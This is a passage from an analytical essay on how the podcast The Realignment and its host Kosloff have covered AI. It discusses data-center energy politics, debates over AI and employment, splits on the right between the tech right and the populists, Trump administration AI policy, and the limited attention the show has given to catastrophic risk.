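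Her predecessor at Roosevelt, Felicia Wong, had debated Steve Teles on the show two months earlier. According to The Realignment, they argued over the role of unions and over whether a politics of greater supply and lower prices can also address inequality. In his account of Arizona, Kosloff sees union involvement as an extra burden on a chip factory, but many on the left consider it one of the reasons to have an industrial policy. Kosloff and Teles returned that May to another complaint from the left, that abundance advocates take too little interest in corporate power and big money.

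The descriptions of these episodes do not mention data centers. Climate and Community Institute's *Data Center Energy Demand Should be Contested* applies the left's objection to data centers, arguing that the public should decide how many to have and what for. Kosloff's list rests on the assumption that more would be better. That is easier to defend for housing, where people already pay for the shortage in their rent. The case that data centers are in short supply depends much more on forecasts of demand for AI.

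### Electricity and local opposition

In May 2026, Kosloff interviewed Representative Josh Harder of the bipartisan Build America Caucus. According to The Realignment's description, they debated "AI-era energy demand" along with housing and education. Kosloff does not appear to have recorded an episode on electricity prices or local opposition to data centers, and this interview is the nearest.

Both are now national issues. A July 2026 Fox News poll found that 70% of voters opposed a data center in their area and 78% supported slowing construction, according to press reports in DebateUS's *Resolved*, a collection of evidence for debaters. Meta, Amazon, Google and about a hundred others have signed the Trump administration's pledge to pay for increased energy costs. The pledge is voluntary, so by Kosloff's test it is so far only an announcement. In August the head of the Environmental Protection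 Agency warned against banning data centers and cited China, the kind of security argument that had worried Kosloff.

The evidence suggests that AI has raised household electricity bills less than the political debate implies. USAFacts concludes that most Americans are probably not yet paying an enormous amount more for electricity because of AI. *The Acid Age*, from the Center on Global Energy Policy, cites an Electric Power Research Institute study which found that data centers lowered average prices through 2024. They probably did this by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more sales. That could change if demand outgrows supply.

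Utilities can also build for demand that never comes. PJM, the largest US grid operator, lowered its forecast of demand growth in January 2026, weeks after expectations of a boom had driven prices at its capacity auction to a record. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy notes that such overestimates can leave consumers paying for underused equipment. Households would then bear part of a loss that the Lawfare speakers had discussed as a problem for investors.

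### Timothy B. Lee's case against mass unemployment

In The Realignment's *Why Artificial Intelligence Won't Cause Mass Unemployment*, released on 16 May 2023, Kosloff interviewed Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. The notes on The Realignment's site link to the essay Lee came to discuss, which was published three weeks before the episode. They also link to FAI, which suggests the foundation's connection with the show goes back at least to that spring.

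Lee (2023), in *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment*, began with venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2011 claim that software was "eating the world". He reviewed the successful internet startups of the following decade and found that Airbnb had a modest share of the lodging business, Uber was a marginal improvement on taxis, and WeWork was a fiasco. Andreessen had expected software to transform health care and education, but people still went to much the same hospitals and schools. Lee thought AI would also mostly affect information work, while most of the economy delivers physical goods and services. Even a machine that understood plumbing perfectly would need a body that could climb ladders and handle small parts, and in 2023 Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, Atlas, crushed everything it picked up.

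Lee also argued that workers could still find jobs if robots improved. People pay for human contact, which is why Starbucks keeps baristas when it could automate its shops. When a machine takes over part of a job, the product gets cheaper and demand may rise. After banks installed hundreds of thousands of ATMs, each branch cost less to run, so they opened more branches and employed about as many tellers in 2010 as in 1980. Total employment also depends on how much people spend. If AI pushes down wages and prices, the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates and Congress can cut taxes or spend more until companies hire again.

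Bank tellers are now a poor example, because their number has fallen a good deal since 2010 as customers moved to banking by phone. Ezra Klein cited a better example in a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When the first electronic spreadsheet appeared in 1979, people predicted mass unemployment for bookkeepers, but the number of accountants quadrupled over the next forty years.

The hardest objection to Lee is that AI may not stay a tool like spreadsheets and ATMs, which did particular tasks and left the rest to people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a camp it calls "the alarmed", who expect AI systems to replace human intellect across many fields within a few years as they become more intelligent and more able to act. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, and would bet "pretty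 strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses. If he is right, Lee's remedy of lower interest rates is weaker too. Lower rates raise spending, but companies can meet the extra demand with more AI wherever it is cheaper than a worker. Lee would then have to rely on jobs that machines cannot do or that customers do not want them to do.

### What the labor market shows

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ enormously. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts Amodei's prediction of 10–20% unemployment with Goldman Sachs's expectation of a rise of about half a percentage point while workers adjust. The data so far look much closer to Goldman Sachs's forecast. The economist Jed Kolko told EconoFact (2026) in July that AI was "very, very present" in investment and stock market figures but was not showing up in broad labor market data, despite several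 careful attempts to find it.

Young workers may be an exception. Using records from the payroll company ADP, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. Companies adjusted employment more than pay, and the declines came mostly in occupations where AI automates the work rather than just assisting with it.

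Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. Some at Google blamed interest rates, and others blamed overhiring by technology companies. Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* calls the AI diagnosis "flawed". The finding holds when the researchers leave out technology firms, which weakens the overhiring explanation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. The effect was still there in June 2026. Brynjolfsson left room for another cause when he told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

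Lee predicted that most companies would use AI coding tools to produce more software, not to cut their engineering staff, so programmers are a good test of his essay. Willison (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that there is now enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI reaches some threshold of capability. Because few regulations protect programmers, Narayanan and Kapoor expect most other professions to be safer still. But SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, names software developers among the early-career workers whose employment has dropped. Companies can keep the engineers they have and hire fewer beginners, a possibility that Lee did not consider.

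Lee's position has changed little. His newsletter predicted that models would keep improving in 2026 but that their full economic impact would take a while. It also reported that Waymo had tripled its weekly driverless rides, which is a real advance in the physical world, though in a vehicle designed for one job. Industrial robots are spreading too, though they are still far from being able to do a plumber's work. China installed 295,000 of them in 2024 and the US 34,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Closing the Strategic Capital Gap*.

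In a 2026 debate on Slow Boring, Lee again argued that change would be gradual, that most jobs are bundles of tasks, and that people will pay for the human touch. His host, Matthew Yglesias, replied that economists rely too heavily on the 250 years since the Industrial Revolution, and that the human touch protects few people because most workers are not stars at anything. Yglesias is more convincing about office work, since customers seldom meet the person who does it. The economist Brad DeLong, who reposted Lee's essay that year, thought Lee deserved a "victory lap", and on total employment he does, for now.

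On *The Realignment* itself, AI and work came up again on 15 May 2025, when Kosloff interviewed John Cassidy of *The New Yorker*. Cassidy's *Capitalism and Its Critics* is a history of capitalism from its opponents' point of view, from the Industrial Revolution to AI. He told EconoFact (2025) that he had the idea in 2016, when Bernie Sanders was attacking capitalism from the left and Trump from the right. The Realignment's *The Rise of Capitalism's Critics on the Nationalist Right* lists "the coming AI disruption" as a subject of discussion, but does not indicate how Cassidy expects AI to affect employment.

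In April 2026 Kosloff and the *New York Times* reporter Noam Scheiber discussed downwardly mobile college graduates who are moving to the economic left. Some are the kind of young worker Brynjolfsson and his colleagues studied. The Realignment's description of the episode points to the "college-for-all" model, universities and government student-debt policy, and does not mention AI.

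## AI in right-of-center politics: the tech right, populists and the safety debate

### Big Tech and the Republican Party before ChatGPT

Kosloff was interested in the technology industry's place in Republican politics well before AI was part of it. In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, TechFreedom interviewed him about how institutions such as Big Tech and the Republican Party were "adapting (or failing to adapt)" to political change. The episode notes don't include his conclusions. Republican complaints about the industry were then mostly about speech, because the large platforms had suspended Trump's accounts that January.

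In the first episode of his own show, in August 2019, Kosloff told listeners that it would cover Trump's election, populist revolts in Europe and "an aggressive and unapologetic China", according to the transcript from Hudson Institute. Populism and concern about China were easy to reconcile on trade, since populists wanted to bring factories home from China, but they conflict on AI. People who worry most about China usually want American companies to build AI faster, while many populists want to slow those companies down.

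The show gave plenty of time to critics of the big technology companies in the spring of 2024, according to the episode list at Play Podcasts. Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty, argued that the internet was broken and that users needed property rights over their data. The reporter Dana Mattioli discussed Amazon's power and the federal antitrust case against it. In a weekend episode, Kosloff and Enjeti discussed the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's claim that smartphones had badly damaged society since 2012. None of these episodes was about AI, but conservatives later made similar complaints about chatbots.

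Kosloff was also meeting people who would later make technology policy for Trump. In December 2023 he moderated an FAI event with Jennifer Pahlka, a technology official under Obama, and Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer of the United States in Trump's first term. Kratsios had earlier been chief of staff at Thiel Capital, the investor Peter Thiel's firm, and was by then a managing director at Scale AI, according to MyPodcastData. The show had released its interview with John Brennan, also of Scale AI, a week before. The three at the event discussed how people from technology companies could do a "tour of duty" in government and why Washington was so rigid. Kratsios returned to government in 2025 as Trump's science adviser and now plays a large part in the administration's AI policy.

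By 2024 the question had changed from how Republicans should treat Silicon Valley to why so much of Silicon Valley was joining them. Kosloff put this question to the *New York Times* reporter Teddy Schleifer and the analyst Samo Burja on a panel at FAI's conference. In The Realignment's *Reboot 2024* (2024), they discussed how far the industry had moved, whether Democrats could win back its political center after Biden, and how much the "techlash", the public turn against technology companies in the late 2010s, had driven founders to the right. If the techlash was a main cause, the alliance rested partly on a shared dislike of progressive critics, and the two sides could still disagree about AI.

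### Three conversations at the start of Trump's second term

Enjeti returned to the show on 21 January 2025, the day after the inauguration. According to The Realignment's *The Trump Vibe Shift Hits Washington*, he and Kosloff discussed how Trump's second term could differ from the first, where it could go wrong, and which old political questions the election had settled. The listed topics do not include AI, perhaps because the episode came too early. Trump announced the Stargate data center project the same day.

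Two weeks later Kosloff interviewed Jon Askonas, a politics professor at the Catholic University of America and a senior fellow at FAI. They discussed how the family and technology affect each other. They also discussed the Trump coalition, which joined the tech right to MAGA populists, older conservatives and MAHA, the health movement around Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Smartphones, pornography and the fight between DOGE (Elon Musk's cost-cutting team) and USAID (the foreign aid agency) appear in the episode's title.

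Askonas had just published an essay on the subject. According to the summary in National Affairs' *Putting Families First*, he argues that conservatives who want to restore the family need a comprehensive theory of technological change. Without one, each new invention will do more damage to family life, but with proper guidance innovation could help families flourish. He therefore rejects both the idea that technology is neutral and the idea that it is an enemy. The difficulty is deciding who would provide that guidance. Conservatives would need more than a theory to stop a company from selling a chatbot to a child, and the obvious means is regulation, which many investors on the tech right had joined Trump to escape.

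The columnist Ross Douthat came on the show on 11 February. Most of the conversation was about religion, but The Realignment's *Why You Should Be Religious & the Rise of the Post-Christian Right* also covers Douthat's recent interview with Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Bannon calls the technology billionaires around Trump "broligarchs" and sees them as latecomers whose interests are opposed to those of Trump's working-class voters. Even so, in The New York Times' *Steve Bannon on ‘Broligarchs’ vs. Populism* (2025), he maintained that Trump was still central to advancing the populist agenda, and he did not conclude that populists should leave the coalition. Kosloff linked to the interview in his notes, but the episode description doesn't indicate what he thought of Bannon's argument.

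### Where the tech right and the populists disagree

The tech right and populists first fought publicly in December 2024, over the H-1B visa, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy defended the visa, and populists attacked it as a way to hold down American wages. Kosloff discussed the dispute in October 2025 with Reihan Salam, president of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. According to Play Podcasts, they used Ramaswamy's complaint that American children choose sleepovers over hard work to explain why the right was turning against skilled immigration.

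AI makes this argument harder to settle, because companies that say they cannot find enough engineers are also building software to do engineers' work. Vice President Vance, the show's first guest, tried to reconcile the two camps in a March 2025 speech. He called himself a member of both and argued that cheap labor is a crutch that keeps companies from innovating. On that view, restricting immigration and encouraging technology both raise wages. That works if new machines make each worker more productive, but populists have little reason to accept Vance's position if AI replaces workers instead.

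A deeper disagreement, about what technology is for, came out in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the nationalist right. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, whom Kosloff had interviewed two years earlier, told the audience that technology founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA Populists Call for Holy War Against Big Tech*, another speaker then looked straight at Sankar and described the AI industry as largely "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists" who want mass unemployment and see humanity as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer, for artificial superintelligence.

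This is a caricature of what AI executives want. Amodei, for one, has presented mass unemployment as a danger. But some people in the industry do look forward to machines that succeed humanity, and a religious conservative would object to that on moral grounds however much faster the economy grew. At the conference, Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative, noted that the government was accelerating AI to beat China and grow the economy, and he found this a poor account of what Americans' future should hold. A populist who thinks this way would have challenged the defense guests more than Kosloff did.

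Some on the tech right have tried to answer the family argument directly. The New Atlantis' *Look at what technologists do, not what they say* describes an interviewer asking Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whether technology itself had harmed the family or had done so only because of its entanglement with the state. Boyle replied that critics pay too much attention to digital technology, and now AI, and should worry more about biological innovation, which she said comes from the biotech industry and not from Silicon Valley. Conservatives who object to embryo selection may well agree with her about biotech. But her answer directs suspicion away from the business her firm invests in, and it doesn't address parents' worries about what chatbots tell teenagers.

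The writer Richard Hanania, in *Why the Tech Right Failed*, is disappointed for the opposite reason. He popularized the term "tech right" and once expected the billionaires to make the Republican coalition more concerned with facts and less populist. He now thinks they may have made it "even dumber", citing Musk's influence on public debate through X and the crypto industry's success in shaping its own regulation. Bannon fears that the billionaires will take over the movement, whereas Hanania thinks they have picked up its habits. Both could be partly right, since founders can win favorable rules for their companies while adopting the movement's style of argument.

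The abundance agenda has a similar problem. In May 2025 Kosloff and Steve Teles discussed the prospects for what Teles calls "dark abundance" during and after the Trump administration, according to Play Podcasts. This is a right-wing form of the agenda that also aims to build more, but with nationalist goals and much less concern for liberal constraints on power. AI fits it naturally, since a government could rush approvals for data centers and power plants in the name of beating China. The result might pass Kosloff's test of whether anything got built but conflict with his liberalism. The episode description does not mention AI, so applying the idea to AI goes beyond what he and Teles are known to have discussed.

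Kosloff kept studying the right after moving away from it. In February 2026 he interviewed Laura Field, the author of *Furious Minds*, about the thinkers behind Trumpism. The interview's description lists the Claremont Institute, the postliberals and the National Conservatives as the branches of their movement. It doesn't include the tech right, perhaps because that group brought the coalition money and staff more than a political philosophy.

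### Kosloff and Enjeti

Enjeti's views on AI are much harder to establish than Kosloff's. He returned to the show twice, once to discuss Trump's second term and once, in March 2026, to discuss the war with Iran. He and Kosloff are known to have discussed an AI product together only once, when they talked about Sora in 2024, and the notes do not separate their opinions. In a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast after the 2024 election, Enjeti spent more than half an hour on immigration and nearly as long on DOGE, both subjects on which the technology billionaires' influence was at issue.

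Kosloff and Enjeti have not voiced any disagreement with each other about AI on *The Realignment*. Enjeti comments on the news at far greater length on *Breaking Points*, so a fair comparison would need to include his comments on AI there. Their politics have diverged, and Enjeti now presents *Breaking Points* from the populist right with a co-host from the left, but inferring their positions on AI from that would be a guess.

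### The Trump administration's AI policy

No known episode of *The Realignment* is about the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, its effort to override state AI laws or the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The episode lists are incomplete for June to September 2025, when the White House published the plan and Congress fought over state laws, so Kosloff may have discussed either of those topics then. The lists have no such gap for the period of the Anthropic dispute.

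The Action Plan, released in July 2025, called for less regulation of AI, faster construction of data centers and power supplies, and exports of American AI to allies. Kevin Frazier, who had interviewed Kosloff on the Lawfare podcast that February, recorded a discussion of the plan with several AI policy researchers within hours of its release, according to Lawfare. The test Kosloff applied to Biden's programs could also be applied to the plan's section on construction.

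The fight over state laws split the right along the lines Bannon had drawn. Technology companies wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, so that they would not face fifty sets of rules. Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley, one of the show's early guests, were among the opponents, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The tech right believes the country needs a single national standard to compete with China, while populists who expect Congress to do nothing believe that blocking state laws would leave families unprotected.

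Kosloff discussed a related subject in March 2026, when he interviewed Michael Laskawy, the editor of *The States Forum Journal*, about why Americans increasingly look to the states for solutions. The interview's description does not mention AI regulation, though it would have been a good example.

The Anthropic dispute came to a head in late February 2026. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. CSIS's *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon* examines the best arguments for each side, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's ultimatum, and two threats he could carry out. He could label the company a "supply chain risk", which could keep defense contractors from using its products, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the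 government direct private companies for national defense.

Kosloff's guests at the Reagan forum had wanted commercial technology companies to work with the armed forces. Anthropic did so, and the dispute was over who then sets limits on how its technology is used. One side can argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight wars, and the other that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe. In the month after the ultimatum, Kosloff released episodes on Iran, the states and industrial mobilization, but none of their descriptions mentions the dispute.

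### Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball

FAI's two best-known writers on AI, Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball, do not appear in the guest lists for October 2023 to early May 2024, October 2024 to May 2025 or October 2025 to June 2026. This is a little surprising, since FAI has sponsored the show and Kosloff has worked at its events.

Hammond, the foundation's chief economist, thinks AI will strain government. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, he looked for a narrow path between a few states and companies holding enormous power and dangerous capabilities spreading to everyone until order breaks down. He told Forethought, a research organization, that AI could overwhelm courts and regulators much as a flood of traffic takes down a website, and that falling transaction costs could lead people to use private substitutes for public services.

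Ball spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the Action Plan. He told 80,000 Hours that he feared locking in a bad arrangement by regulating too early. He still takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence is coming soon, and he favors technical defenses that would be useful whatever the forecast. He left FAI in 2026 to build a policy team at OpenAI, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

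Both men would have complicated the division of the right into builders and populists. Hammond made an AI-focused case for Trump in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Under Trump?* (2024), yet he expects AI to threaten the institutions that conservatives want to preserve. His "AI and Leviathan" essays, the subject of Tech Policy Podcast's *AI and State Capacity*, are about whether government can cope with AI at all. Kosloff has discussed state capacity mostly as the ability to get things built.

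Ball, who wrote much of Trump's plan, has since criticized the administration. He told Derek Thompson, the co-author of *Abundance*, on *Plain English with Derek Thompson* that the Anthropic affair was another sign of a scattershot policy and a government unprepared for what AI can do. He also told the conservative writer Aaron Renn that skeptics on the American right are likely to get left behind. That may be true of lawyers and programmers who refuse to use AI, but it does not answer Toscano, who objects to where the technology is taking people.

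### Catastrophic risk

As far as is known, the show came closest to catastrophic AI risk in its March 2024 interview with Admiral James Stavridis and Elliot Ackerman. The interview lasted 26 minutes, about half the usual length, and also covered domestic division and corporate power. In Stavridis and Ackerman's novel *2054*, a breakthrough in AI makes it possible to assassinate an American president from a distance, and governments and private actors compete to control what comes next. The danger in the story depends mainly on who gets the technology first. AI safety researchers also worry that nobody could control a system more capable than its makers.

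In January 2026, George Dougherty, who wrote *Beast in the Machine*, argued that "universal precision" is a more important change in warfare than drones themselves, and that it would make battlefields 100 to 1,000 times more lethal. He and Kosloff also discussed how small states and armed groups were innovating faster than the US. If so, more American military AI would not be enough to keep the country safe, because groups that are hard to deter can use the same methods.

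Kosloff is willing to discuss frightening subjects. A week after the Stavridis interview, he spoke for 48 minutes with Annie Jacobsen, who wrote a minute-by-minute account of a hypothetical nuclear war. They discussed how adversaries could keep lines of communication open to prevent a fatal miscalculation. Similar questions arise about military AI, but the descriptions of his AI interviews do not mention them.

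No AI safety researcher is known to have appeared on the show, though the episode lists for 2023 have a gap and could be missing one. The closest guest is probably Paul Scharre, interviewed in early 2023, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kosloff's known AI episode that month was an interview with Timothy B. Lee about jobs.

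Kosloff is not known to have called fears of AI catastrophe exaggerated or to have argued that safety rules would let China win the AI race. His preference for authors with new books on politics, economics or war would by itself lead to few safety researchers as guests. But a show about the American right could still have included them. In American Compass' *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?*, the conservative economist Oren Cass debated Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence will end in human extinction. Cass was skeptical and pressed them on whether meaningful safeguards were possible.
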